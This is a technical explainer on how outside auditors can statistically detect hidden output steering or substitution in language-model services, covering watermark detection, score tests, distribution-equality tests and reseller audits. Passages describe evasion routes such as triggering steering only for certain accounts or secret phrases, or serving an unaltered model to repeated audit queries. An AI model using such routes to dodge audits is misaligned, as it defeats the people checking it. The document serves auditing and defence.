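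For the green-list watermark, $\zeta_t$ is the green list and $Y_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise. Under the null hypothesis, $Y_t$ is 1 with probability $\gamma$, even for very common words, because the key sets a new green list for each context. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) notes that more elaborate tests offer no advantage over counting green tokens here. The order of the zeros and ones doesn't matter, so the number of ones contains all the information.

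Other watermarks produce a $Y_t$ with many possible values, so the verifier must choose how to score it. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI implemented internally, the software gives every token $w$ a pseudorandom number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of $(\log U_w) / P_w$, where $P_w$ is the token's probability. The pivotal statistic $Y_t$ is the $U_w$ of the chosen token. It is uniform between 0 and 1 if the writer lacked the key, and tends to be closer to 1 in watermarked text. The verifier adds up $h(Y_t)$ over the text for some scoring function $h$. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed this watermark, suggested $h(Y) = -\log(1 - Y)$, but many other functions would work.

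Li and colleagues rank these functions by how quickly the probability of missing a watermark shrinks as the text gets longer, with the false-positive rate held fixed. Their worst-case standard, which statisticians call a minimax criterion, compares each function's slowest rate over a class of possible distributions. Aaronson's rule fell short by this standard.

The class can't include every distribution, because the watermark leaves no trace when a model is certain of the next token. If such cases were included, every rule would be useless in the worst case. Li and colleagues therefore require the most likely token to have a probability of at most $1 - \Delta$. In a sample of about 5,000 steps from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, 70% met this condition for $\Delta = 0.01$. In the other 30%, the model was nearly certain of the next token, so those steps add hardly any evidence.

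### Why a promoted list needs one

An auditor looking for steering has no $\zeta_t$. A company would promote "reliable" after brand A's name because of what the word means, and an unsteered model's probabilities also depend on meaning. Whether a token is on the list is therefore related to the model's probabilities even without steering, so $\gamma T$ is the wrong expected count of listed tokens.

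The error can be very large. Suppose the promoted list contains 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so $\gamma = 0.01$, and the auditor has collected 20,000 tokens of answers. The watermark formula gives an expected count of 200 promoted tokens. If the promoted words are fairly common and make up 3% of the unsteered assistant's text, an honest service will produce about 600 of them and score $z = 28$. If they are rare and make up 0.3%, an honest service will produce about 60. A bias of $\delta = 0.5$ would raise this to about 99, and the formula would still give a $z$ of about −7.

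The watermark in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) works almost exactly like a fixed promoted list. Zhao and colleagues draw one green list at random and use it for every token, which makes the watermark harder to remove by editing. They prove that sufficiently varied text from other sources rarely gets a high $z$. However, the probability in this proof is over the random choice of list, for a text fixed in advance, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular list will give the right false-positive rate across many texts.

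A test for a known list of promoted words, called green tokens, sometimes raises more false alarms than it should. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested 100 random, fixed green lists on 10,000 unwatermarked news texts of 200 tokens each. The false alarm rate should have been 1%, but with the worst list it was 17%. When the green list changed with the preceding token, the worst rate was 1.7%, and when it changed with the two preceding tokens, it was 1.1%. This is probably because a fixed list gives common words like "the" and "and" the same status in every text. If many of them happen to be green, nearly every text has more green tokens than expected. A list that a company chose for its meaning, rather than at random, could be further from the expected rate.

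*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* advises against adjusting the threshold for each list, because the right threshold would then depend on the kind of text under test. A steering auditor can't avoid that dependence and has to use a reference copy to measure how often the promoted words normally appear in answers to the same prompts.

### A score test for a small bias

If the auditor can run the reference copy and read its probabilities, they feed it the prompt and the service's answer. At each step $t$, they add up the probabilities of all tokens on the promoted list to get a total, $p_t$.

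Adding $\delta$ to the logits of these tokens doesn't change how probable they are relative to each other, or the other tokens relative to each other. The auditor therefore loses nothing by recording only whether each token is on the list. Let $x_t$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The Neyman-Pearson ratio from the brand example now has a different probability at each step, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(\delta) = \delta \sum_t x_t - \sum_t \log(1 - p_t + p_t e^{\delta})$$

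The auditor usually doesn't know $\delta$. For a small bias, what matters is how steeply $\ell$ rises as $\delta$ moves away from zero. Its derivative at $\delta = 0$, which statisticians call the score, is $\sum_t (x_t - p_t)$, the actual number of promoted tokens minus the expected number. Under the null hypothesis, each term has mean zero and variance $p_t(1-p_t)$ given the text before it, and the terms are uncorrelated. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the test statistic:

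$$z = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - p_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

In a long sample from an unsteered service, this statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution. If every $p_t$ equals $\gamma$, it reduces to the watermark formula.

If an auditor tests 200 positions at which the promoted list has a reference probability of 0.3, an unsteered service should produce 60 promoted tokens on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = 6.48$. A bias of $\delta = 0.5$ raises the probability to 0.414 and the expected count to 82.8, so the expected $z$ is $22.8/6.48$, or about 3.5. A linear approximation, $z \approx \delta\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}$, gives 3.2. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is 1.645 and the test would detect this bias about 96% of the time. With the watermark threshold of 4, it would detect the bias only about a third of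 the time. The auditor can also estimate the strength of the bias by dividing the excess count by the variance, which gives $22.8/42 = 0.54$, close to the true 0.5.

The 200 positions in this example are unusually informative. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fixed list produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\delta^2/8$ per token, which is 0.031 at $\delta = 0.5$. A position with $p_t = 0.3$ yields 0.028. An answer about laptops might contain only one such position, where the assistant names a brand, so the auditor would need 200 answers. If the list instead consisted of ordinary adjectives with a combined reference probability of 0.1% at each step, the bias would raise their expected count in 20,000 tokens from 20 to 33, for a $z$ of about 2.9.

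The auditor must calculate $p_t$ separately at each position because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the same logit bias changes a token's probability by different amounts after different text. To study their learned bias vector, they ran the original model over text generated with the bias and recorded how much the bias had changed the log-probability of each token that appeared. The sum of these changes over a text is the log of the Neyman-Pearson ratio for that vector. An auditor with the company's complete vector could use this sum as the test statistic.

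Calculating $p_t$ from the preceding text also accounts for repeated mentions. Once an answer has recommended brand A, the reference copy gives that name a high probability in the following sentences, so further mentions barely exceed the expected number. An estimate of $\delta$ therefore measures the push at each step. The effect on users may be larger, because one extra mention at the start can change the rest of the answer.

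The auditor's list of promoted tokens may be slightly wrong. In the example, the promoted tokens have a combined probability of 0.3. If the auditor knows only some of them, with a combined probability of 0.2, the expected $z$ falls from 3.5 to 2.7. If the list includes all of them but also unpromoted tokens with a combined probability of 0.2, the expected $z$ falls to 2.3. Both mistakes are easy to make, because "reliable" and "Reliable" are usually different tokens and a brand name can consist of several. If the service returns only text, the auditor also has to split it into tokens again.

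### When the reference probabilities are wrong

The score test is only as good as its values of $p_t$. If the reference copy's values are wrong by an amount $\varepsilon_t$ at each step, an honest service has an expected $z$ of

$$\frac{\sum_t \varepsilon_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

Like a consistent rounding error, a consistent error in the reference copy's probabilities makes $z$ grow with the square root of the sample size, even without steering. If the reference copy gives the list of promoted words a probability of 0.28 when the true value for an unsteered service is 0.30, the expected $z$ is 0.6 after 200 positions and 4.5 after 10,000.

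A wrong temperature produces this kind of error. For example, the auditor might calculate $p_t$ at a temperature of 1 when the service samples at 0.7. Lower temperatures favour the more likely option. With two options, a promoted one with a probability of 0.30 falls to 0.23, and over 200 positions an honest service has an expected $z$ of −2.2. If the service then adds a bias of 0.5 after applying the temperature, the expected $z$ is only 0.9 instead of 3.5, so the test would probably miss it. If the promoted option starts at 0.70, the lower temperature raises it to 0.77, and an honest service has an expected $z$ of +2.2, enough for a false alarm at the 5% level.

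A bias raises the probability of the promoted words whether they start out more or less likely than the alternatives, but a lower temperature raises it only when they start out more likely and lowers it when they start out less likely. An auditor can help distinguish the two by including both kinds of question and looking at the results separately.

The reference copy may also lack part of the service's input. Li and colleagues note that a watermark verifier usually can't calculate the model's probabilities, even with complete access to the model, because it doesn't have the prompt. A steering auditor writes the user's message but may not see the system prompt. A legitimate instruction there, such as "recommend products available in Europe", could raise brand A's probability and look like a logit bias. Bahri and Wieting object to a standard practice in other research on detecting AI text,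 which is to calculate an answer's probability as if there had been no prompt.

### Testing for a known slant without a word list

Sometimes the auditor knows the direction of the steering but not the words. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with training data in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They had language models write stories and code under a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, then removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group. The remaining texts looked harmless, and a list of suspicious words would not have helped.

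Their screening test relies on an approximate property called log-linearity. The log-probability that a model gives to a response behaves roughly like the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the user's prompt and response. If this holds, texts written under a biased instruction should on average become more probable when a model sees that instruction again. For each text $r_i$ written in answer to prompt $p_i$, they calculated

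$$w_i = \log p(r_i \mid p_i, s_b) - \log p(r_i \mid p_i)$$

where $s_b$ is the suspected instruction. This is again a Neyman-Pearson ratio, with the biased instruction as the alternative hypothesis.

Almost any added sentence changes these probabilities somewhat, so the average of $w_i$ means little by itself. Cho and colleagues compared it with the averages for 20 control sentences with the same grammatical form but a neutral meaning, such as a statement about volcanoes instead of one about a religious group. They flagged a dataset if the suspected instruction's average was more than three standard deviations above the mean of the controls.

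The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. Of the six datasets for each stereotype, it flagged all six for religion, five for race, three for social class and one for gender. It worked better on stories than on code, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. The bias came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect token reweighting.

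Cho and colleagues also had each model score only data it had written. When they scored data with a model from a different family, $z$ rose for every sentence they tried, and neutral data triggered false alarms. The control sentences evidently didn't cancel the mismatch between the models, so comparing against controls can't replace a good reference copy.

Controls can still help an auditor who has a promoted list and a nearly correct reference copy. The auditor could run the score test on brand A and on 20 competing brands with similar reference probabilities. A small difference in temperature should shift all the brands' scores similarly, whereas steering towards brand A would raise its score and slightly lower the others. The comparison is fair only if the auditor chooses the control brands before looking at the results.

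## Can an outsider detect a reweighting rule that is secret?

The score test needs a list of promoted words and a reference copy. An auditor who has neither can only look for signs that some reweighting rule is in use. Researchers have studied a similar problem with watermarks, which is whether someone without the key can tell that a service uses one. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of watermark. The tests assume that the tester has black-box access and can't set the temperature. Each test relies on a side effect of one family, so it can detect steering only if the steering has the same side effect.

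### Finding a green list without the key

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark, the green list depends only on the last few tokens, so a tester can change the list by changing those tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues prompt the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence and adds a fruit, so the digits come directly before its choice. Ten openings and nine digits give 90 combinations, and the tester collects 100 answers for each. Digits suit this test because changing 3333 to 7777 should have little effect on which fruit an ordinary model chooses.

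The tester first tries different lists of fruit until the model's choices vary, then tracks the most common fruit. Suppose it is plums, and that plums make up a share $\hat p$ of the answers for one combination. The estimated logit is $\log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$. For opening $i$ and digit $j$, the test assumes

$$\ell_{ij} = a + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a$ is the model's own preference for plums, $b_j$ is the watermark's effect after digit $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Without a watermark, every $b_j$ is zero. With $\delta = 2$ and a temperature of 1, a fruit that the model would normally choose 30% of the time rises to 76% after a digit that makes it the only green fruit. It falls to about 5% after a digit that makes it the only red one.

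If the 90 logits form a grid with one row per opening and one column per digit, a watermark moves whole columns up or down. The tester subtracts each row's median from its logits, which removes any preference tied to the opening. The typical variance within a row gives a noise level $\hat\sigma$, and the tester flags every logit more than $1.96\hat\sigma$ above or below its row's median. For each column, $c_j$ is the number of high flags or the number of low flags, whichever is larger. The test statistic is

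$$S = \max_j c_j - \min_j c_j$$

With ten openings, $S$ can reach 10 if one digit shifts the choice after every opening and another digit never does. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles of the 90 logits then gives the p-value.

### Repeated texts and remembered contexts

Fixed-sampling watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and replace the random numbers used to draw tokens. The key is a fixed, circular list of numbers, and each answer starts at a random point in it. The same prompt and starting point always give the same text, so a list of length $K$ allows at most $K$ different answers to a prompt. The expected number of different texts among $n$ answers is

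$$K\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

A set of 1,000 answers should contain about 251 different texts if the list has 256 numbers, and about 791 if it has 2,048. An ordinary model should write 1,000 different texts if the prompt is open-ended enough. Gloaguen and colleagues use the prompt "This is the story of" and compare the first 50 tokens of each continuation.

Cache-augmented watermarks store the contexts they have already used and skip the watermark when one recurs. This protects the overall distribution of the text, but it lets a tester sample both with and without the watermark. The tester prompts the model to repeat a random string and then pick one of two fruits. Repeating the prompt immediately shows how often the model picks each fruit without the watermark, because the string is now in the cache. The tester gets the watermarked rate by waiting until the cache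 has been cleared before repeating the prompt, and then uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, to check whether the rates differ.

| Test | Answers needed | Estimated cost | p-value, GPT-4 | p-value, Claude 3 | p-value, Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | about 9,000 | under $3 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed sampling | 1,000 | under $0.30 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
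| Cache-augmented | 150 | about $0.10 | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

The costs assume GPT-4o prices in November 2024. The tests found no watermark on the three commercial services, but none of the providers had said it used one, so the results don't show whether the tests would find a watermark on a commercial service.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their tests on seven open models, knowing whether each was watermarked. The median p-value over 100 runs fell below 0.05 only when the model had the kind of watermark that the test is designed to detect. The green-list test raised false alarms in at most 5% of runs on any unwatermarked model, but its power was less consistent. On LLaMA2-13B, with $\delta = 2$ and half the vocabulary green, it detected the watermark in 54% of runs, and on Qwen2-7B the median p-value stayed above 0.05 for two of the eight green-list settings. The published success rates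 for Yi1.5-9B can't all be right, since several are 0% at the 5% level and 100% at the stricter 1% level.

Some simple ways of hiding a green list didn't work. The test still detected the list on LLaMA3-8B when the service switched the watermark off for every second query, and on three other models when the service chose at random among three keys.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, use one method to detect several families of watermark. They ask the model to write a meaningless string such as "abcd" before answering a question. Changing the string changes the watermark's key, which should shift the answers to two similar questions in the same direction. On four open models, the similarity between the two shifts was 0.02 to 0.05 without a watermark and 0.33 to 0.53 with a green-list watermark. For fixed-sampling watermarks,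 they have the model write a few random words first, because answers that start with the same words probably used the same part of the key. They also found that mixing several keys makes a watermark harder to identify.

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works without the key, but it tests whether a particular text carries a watermark by comparing the text with watermarked distributions. This makes it less useful to an auditor who doesn't know whether the service reweights anything.

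### A test on a commercial service with a watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU on or after 2 August carry the watermark from launch. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, used this change to try the green-list test on a commercial model that its provider says is watermarked. He describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text with undisclosed settings. Gloaguen and colleagues had already detected SynthID-Text on an open model, Gemma-7B.

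The test found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text, like the cache-augmented schemes, skips the watermark after a context it has already seen. The test's prompt contains the digits that the model then copies. If the software counts the prompt as text already seen, it switches the watermark off where the tester measures it. Desyatirikov made this small change to a watermarked copy of Qwen2.5-3B, and $S$ fell from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark. He doesn't claim that Claude's software works this way.

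Collecting more answers can't fix this, and it doesn't always help with a weak watermark either. With SynthID-Text at its weakest setting, the test succeeded in only 13% of trials at 1,000 answers per combination. At the next weakest setting, ten answers were enough every time. The threshold depends on how much the logits vary between prompts, and that variation remains however precisely the tester measures them.

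When Desyatirikov described the digits in the prompt instead of writing them out, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3, the test also reported a watermark on the unwatermarked Qwen model. This false alarm occurred because naming a digit in the instruction had made the model favour certain fruits.

His final version showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without them. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the average share of the tracked fruit differed by up to 57 percentage points between final digits, compared with 7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was listed as watermarked at the time. The planned test gave a p-value of 0.0005 for Fable, but Desyatirikov reported the result as inconclusive. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others,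 which alone could have produced a pattern. An unwatermarked Qwen3-8B also showed a difference of 59 points with this prompt.

By November 2026, Anthropic also listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked. Desyatirikov repeated the prompts and found that Sonnet's difference had grown from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals. The effects of individual digits closely matched those on Fable (correlation 0.86). Haiku 4.5 was also listed by then but showed no clear shift, which he can't explain. The Sonnet comparison is the best evidence in the study because it compares the model with its own earlier answers, so a lasting preference for certain digits can't explain the change. An unannounced model update could, but it would be unlikely to reproduce Fable's pattern by chance.

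### Why a constant promotion passes unnoticed

Suppose a service adds $\delta$ to the logit of "plums" at every step, whatever the context. Every logit in the grid then becomes

$$\ell'_{ij} = \ell_{ij} + \frac{\delta}{T}$$

The test cannot detect a promotion that shifts every logit equally. If the service raises plums from 30% to 41% everywhere, the logits move from −0.85 to −0.35. Each row's median rises by the same amount, so subtracting it removes the change. The variances stay the same, and so do the flags, $S$ and the p-value. With a finite number of answers, the random scatter changes slightly, but no column stands out. The test also misses a promotion that depends only on the opening of the sentence, because that shifts a whole row.

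The other tests also miss a constant promotion. The service still draws new random numbers for each answer, so it doesn't repeat texts more often than an ordinary model with the same probabilities. It has no cache, so both phases of the cache test give the same rate. Liu and colleagues' method subtracts the result for one string from the result for another, which cancels a constant bias. The negative results for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore no evidence against such steering.

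Steering that depends on the preceding words could leave a pattern in the columns. To check whether a company makes "reliable" more likely only after brand A's name, an auditor could replace the digits with brand names and the fruits with adjectives. However, an unsteered model also describes different brands in different words, so its columns would differ too. As Desyatirikov points out, the test can't distinguish such a native preference from a watermark, so the auditor again needs a reference copy.

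Asking the model to choose among a few words is still useful because its answers can be used to estimate its logits. Gloaguen and colleagues recovered the strength of a watermark's bias this way on several models. An auditor could ask the service to choose among four brands and compare how often it picks each one with how often the reference copy does. Because the question is artificial, this test would miss steering that the company restricts to ordinary requests for advice.

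### Watermarks that leave the distribution unchanged

Some watermarks are much harder to detect because they don't make any word more likely overall. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark distortion-free if, for any next-token distribution $\mu$ and any token $y$,

$$\Pr_{\xi}\left[\Gamma(\xi, \mu) = y\right] = \mu(y)$$

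Here $\xi$ is a random number from the key and $\Gamma$ is the rule that uses it to choose a token. The two-token toy model satisfies this condition, so someone without the key sees only ordinary text.

This guarantee covers a single answer, averaged over all possible keys, whereas a service uses one key many times. Kuditipudi and colleagues' fixed-sampling scheme is distortion-free, yet Gloaguen and colleagues can detect it because answers that reuse the same part of the key repeat each other. A longer key makes these repeats rarer but takes more work to check.

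The definition averages over random keys, so a scheme would still meet it even if the company tried many keys and kept one that happens to favour brand A in useful places. The served distribution would then be slanted, and an auditor with a reference copy could measure that slant like any other.

Cryptographers use a stronger condition called undetectability. Let $A$ be any efficient test that can send the service many prompts, read the answers and return 1 if it decides that there is a watermark. The difference

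$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{watermarked}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{original}) = 1]\right|$$

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter such as the key length, and "negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than one over any such power. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) requires this for every efficient adversary, not just for the known tests. Unlimited computing power might still reveal the watermark, for example by trying every key.

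*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with the first undetectable scheme that provably survives some editing. As Gloaguen and colleagues describe it, the service writes without a watermark until the text contains enough randomness, then uses that text to generate the random numbers for the rest. Two answers almost never share starting text, so the repetition that reveals a fixed key doesn't occur. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the scheme impractical so far, mainly because it generates text slowly. When they added a similar condition to Aaronson's watermark, their test weakened faster than the detector that uses the key.

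*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) replaces the random numbers used for sampling with codewords, strings that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after many errors. The service makes a new codeword for every answer, so an outsider sees no connection between answers, however many they collect. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as solving random equations that contain errors, are hard for computers.

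### Why effective steering can't hide the same way

Christ and Gunn value undetectability partly because it protects quality. If no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked text from the original, then no efficiently computable quality score will noticeably change. The same reasoning limits steering. An undetectable rule can't noticeably change the share of answers that recommend brand A, because that share is also efficiently computable.

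Let $E$ be an event that the auditor can check in each answer, such as a recommendation of brand A. Suppose steering raises its probability by $\Delta$ on prompts that the auditor can send. The auditor collects $n$ independent answers from the service and $n$ from the reference copy, and reports steering if the service's rate is higher by more than $\Delta/2$. Without steering, the expected difference is 0, and with steering it is $\Delta$. To make a mistake in either case, the observed difference has to miss its expected value by at least $\Delta/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages of independent observations stray from their expected values, gives

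$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le e^{-n\Delta^2/4}$$

To keep the error probability at or below 5% in both cases, $n = 12/\Delta^2$ answers from each source are enough, whatever the base rate. Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,200 answers from each source, and detecting a shift of one point takes at most 120,000. In the brand example, a bias of 0.5 adds 11.4 points, so the bound is about 920 answers from each source, compared with the 217 that the normal approximation gave for a known kind of question and 80% power.

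The calculation applies whether the company steers with a fixed list, a list that changes with a secret key, or a separate model that picks the words. If steering makes $E$ measurably more frequent, an outsider can detect the steering by counting $E$. A steering method can meet the definition of undetectability only if it changes the probability of every checkable event by a negligible amount, in which case it has no checkable effect on users.

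This holds only with enough answers, and a very small $\Delta$ can still matter to a large company. A shift of 0.1 percentage points would add 1,000 mentions of brand A to every million answers. Detecting it could take 12 million answers from each source. At the prices Gloaguen and colleagues assumed, 12 million short answers from the service would cost up to about 4,000 dollars, so money might not be the main obstacle. Small numerical differences between the service and the reference copy could also produce a shift of this size.

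### Where the argument fails

Without a reference copy, the auditor can measure that a service recommends brand A in 41% of its answers but can't calculate $\Delta$, because an unsteered model might have the same rate due to its training data. Collecting more answers makes the 41% estimate more precise but doesn't provide the missing 30% baseline. Stored answers from an earlier date can serve as the baseline if the steering began later, as Sonnet 5's did in Desyatirikov's comparison. If the service has steered its answers since launch, the old answers contain the same bias.

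The auditor also has to send prompts that trigger the steering. If only a fraction $q$ of the prompts do so, the average shift falls to $q\Delta$ and the required number of answers rises by a factor of $1/q^2$. If one prompt in twenty triggers the steering, that factor is 400. A company could also make the trigger depend on the user's account or on a secret phrase, in which case an auditor might never see a steered answer. Opposite shifts can also cancel in the average. An assistant that recommends an expensive brand more often to wealthy users and less often to everyone else could have a normal average rate, although comparing the two groups would reveal the difference.

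The last requirement is an event that someone can check. A program can find a brand name, but it can't easily decide whether an answer treats brand A's faults too kindly. If a judge correctly marks 80% of slanted answers but also wrongly marks 20% of fair ones, the measured shift is $0.6\Delta$, and the same bound requires 2.8 times as many answers. If the judge marks the same share of slanted and fair answers, it can't reveal the shift however many answers are collected.

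## How do text-only tests compare a service with a trusted copy?

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model, but no list of promoted words to count and no reliable judge, can compare whole answers from the service and the copy and look for any difference. Researchers developed such tests mainly to catch companies that serve a compressed or substituted model. None of the experiments below used a fixed list of promoted words, so estimates of how well the tests would detect that kind of steering rely partly on calculation.

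### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference copy, then estimates how far apart the two sets of answers are. Their measure is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt:

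$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v, v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, v)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the reference copy, and $v$ and $v'$ are independent answers from the service. The first two terms are the average similarities within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sources. If both sources have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

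The Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, worked best in their experiments. For example, if each word is a token, "Choose brand A" agrees with "Choose brand B" at two positions and with "Try brand A" at two. "Choose brand B" and "Try brand A" agree only on "brand". Identical three-word answers agree at all three positions.

Suppose the reference copy wrote the first two answers and the service wrote the third twice. The average similarity is 2 within the reference sample, 3 within the service's sample and 1.5 between them, so the estimated MMD is $2 + 3 - 2 \times 1.5 = 2$. Two answers per source are far too few to conclude anything. Gao and colleagues calibrated the test by comparing the reference copy with itself 1,000 times, and a permutation test had similar power.

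With the Hamming kernel, the MMD has a simple form. Let $P_i(w)$ be the probability that the reference copy puts token $w$ at position $i$, and $Q_i(w)$ the same probability for the service. Two reference answers agree at position $i$ with probability $\sum_w P_i(w)^2$, and the other two terms work the same way. Together they give

$$\text{MMD} = \sum_i \sum_w \left(P_i(w) - Q_i(w)\right)^2$$

If every answer ends in brand A or brand B, and a bias of 0.5 raises A from 30% to 41.4%, each brand's probability changes by 0.114. The MMD is then $2 \times 0.114^2 = 0.026$.

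The formula also shows that the Hamming kernel compares only the token probabilities at each position. Gao and colleagues note that these can be the same for two different distributions. For example, one assistant might write "A excels" half the time and "B disappoints" the other half, while another writes "A disappoints" and "B excels" equally often. The first assistant favors A and the second favors B, but the Hamming MMD between them is zero.

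A kernel that gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise can eventually detect any difference, but it needs enormous samples because long answers almost never repeat exactly. A much narrower kernel gives 1 when both answers mention brand A and 0 otherwise. The MMD then becomes $(p' - p)^2$, the squared difference between the two mention rates, so counting a known word is a special case of this method.

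### How strong the tested changes were

In the main experiment, each set of prompts contained 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model continued each passage for up to 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues tested five models from the Llama and Mistral families at $\alpha = 0.05$. The reference copy was the full-precision model. The altered versions included a watermarked one and several quantized ones, which were compressed by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits.

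With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing the 16-bit version (fp16) from the 32-bit original, and its power rose only slowly with more answers. Other tests detected that change every time once they had enough answers. The Hamming test therefore needs relatively few answers to detect the larger changes, but it can miss a real difference that hardly affects its position-by-position totals.

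The only reweighting in this experiment was Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list watermark with a bias of 2.5. Subtle steering needs far less bias than that, since 2.5 would raise brand A from 30% to 84%. Even so, the test's power against the watermark ranged from 54% to 100% across the five main models and was only 43% on Gemma-2 9B, one of three additional models.

Power also fell when the test compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor may have to do if a service returns only text. For Mistral 7B, power dropped from 72% to 23%. Collecting more answers can make up for this. On Llama-3 8B, the character-based test detected the watermark 62% of the time with 10 answers per prompt and every time with 50.

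The 77.4% figure doesn't apply to mild steering because the MMD depends on the square of the shift. In the brand example, a bias of 2.5 moves the probability by 54 percentage points, a bias of 0.5 by 11.4 and a bias of 0.1 by 2.1. The MMD at that position is about 22 times smaller at 0.5 than at 2.5, and about 630 times smaller at 0.1. The required sample grows by roughly the same factor. Unlike a promoted list, a watermark affects almost every token, which adds evidence, but its green list changes with the preceding token, so some of its effects cancel when the test adds up each position.

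### Two audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single company. The endpoints covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The auditors counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. They used a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.01 and repeated each test ten times. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

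The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks AI. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Its answers also looked less varied than the original's, but the test can't identify the cause.

The other 20 endpoints passed, but this is weak evidence that nobody was reweighting their outputs. Gao and colleagues ran their watermarked models through the same strict procedure. Its detection rate depended on the model and prompts, ranging from 0% of trials for Llama-3.1 8B with Wikipedia prompts to 85% for the same model with programming tasks.

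*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, used the same test on companies that resell access to other companies' models. It found 17 such unofficial services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, the auditors examined three of them, each offering eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The weights of the OpenAI and Google models aren't public, so the auditors used the official services as their reference.

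Of 66 tests of three resellers on four benchmarks, 40 found a difference at $\alpha = 0.05$. If all the resellers had been faithful, we would expect about three rejections. One reseller failed 19 of its 22 tests, another failed 14 and the third failed 7. A separate fingerprinting method, which matches answers to a database of known models, failed to confirm the advertised model for 11 of the 24 endpoints. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

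Zhang and colleagues also checked the equality test on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of the honest endpoints and missed 18.7% of those that secretly served another model. Even when GLM-4-9B answered in place of GPT-5, the test missed the swap 18% of the time. A mild bias changes a model's answers far less than replacing the model does.

The results here also depended on the choice of prompts. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of three resellers, yet the equality test found no difference at any of the resellers on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning budget to save money, but they stress that such differences don't establish cause or intent.

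An audit that uses the official service as its reference also can't detect whether the official provider is steering its own model. A reseller that passed on the steered answers unchanged would show the same slant, so the test would find no difference.

### Ranking one answer among many

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt to the service about ten times. A company that noticed the repetition could answer those requests with an unaltered model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by asking the service each question only once. Their auditor needs the reference model's weights and proceeds as follows:

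1. Send each of $n$ prompts to the service once and to the reference copy $m$ times. Zhu and colleagues set both numbers to 100.
2. Score every answer. At each position, the reference copy ranks the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. If those ranks are 1, 1, 4 and 1, the score is $(\ln 4)/4 = 0.35$.
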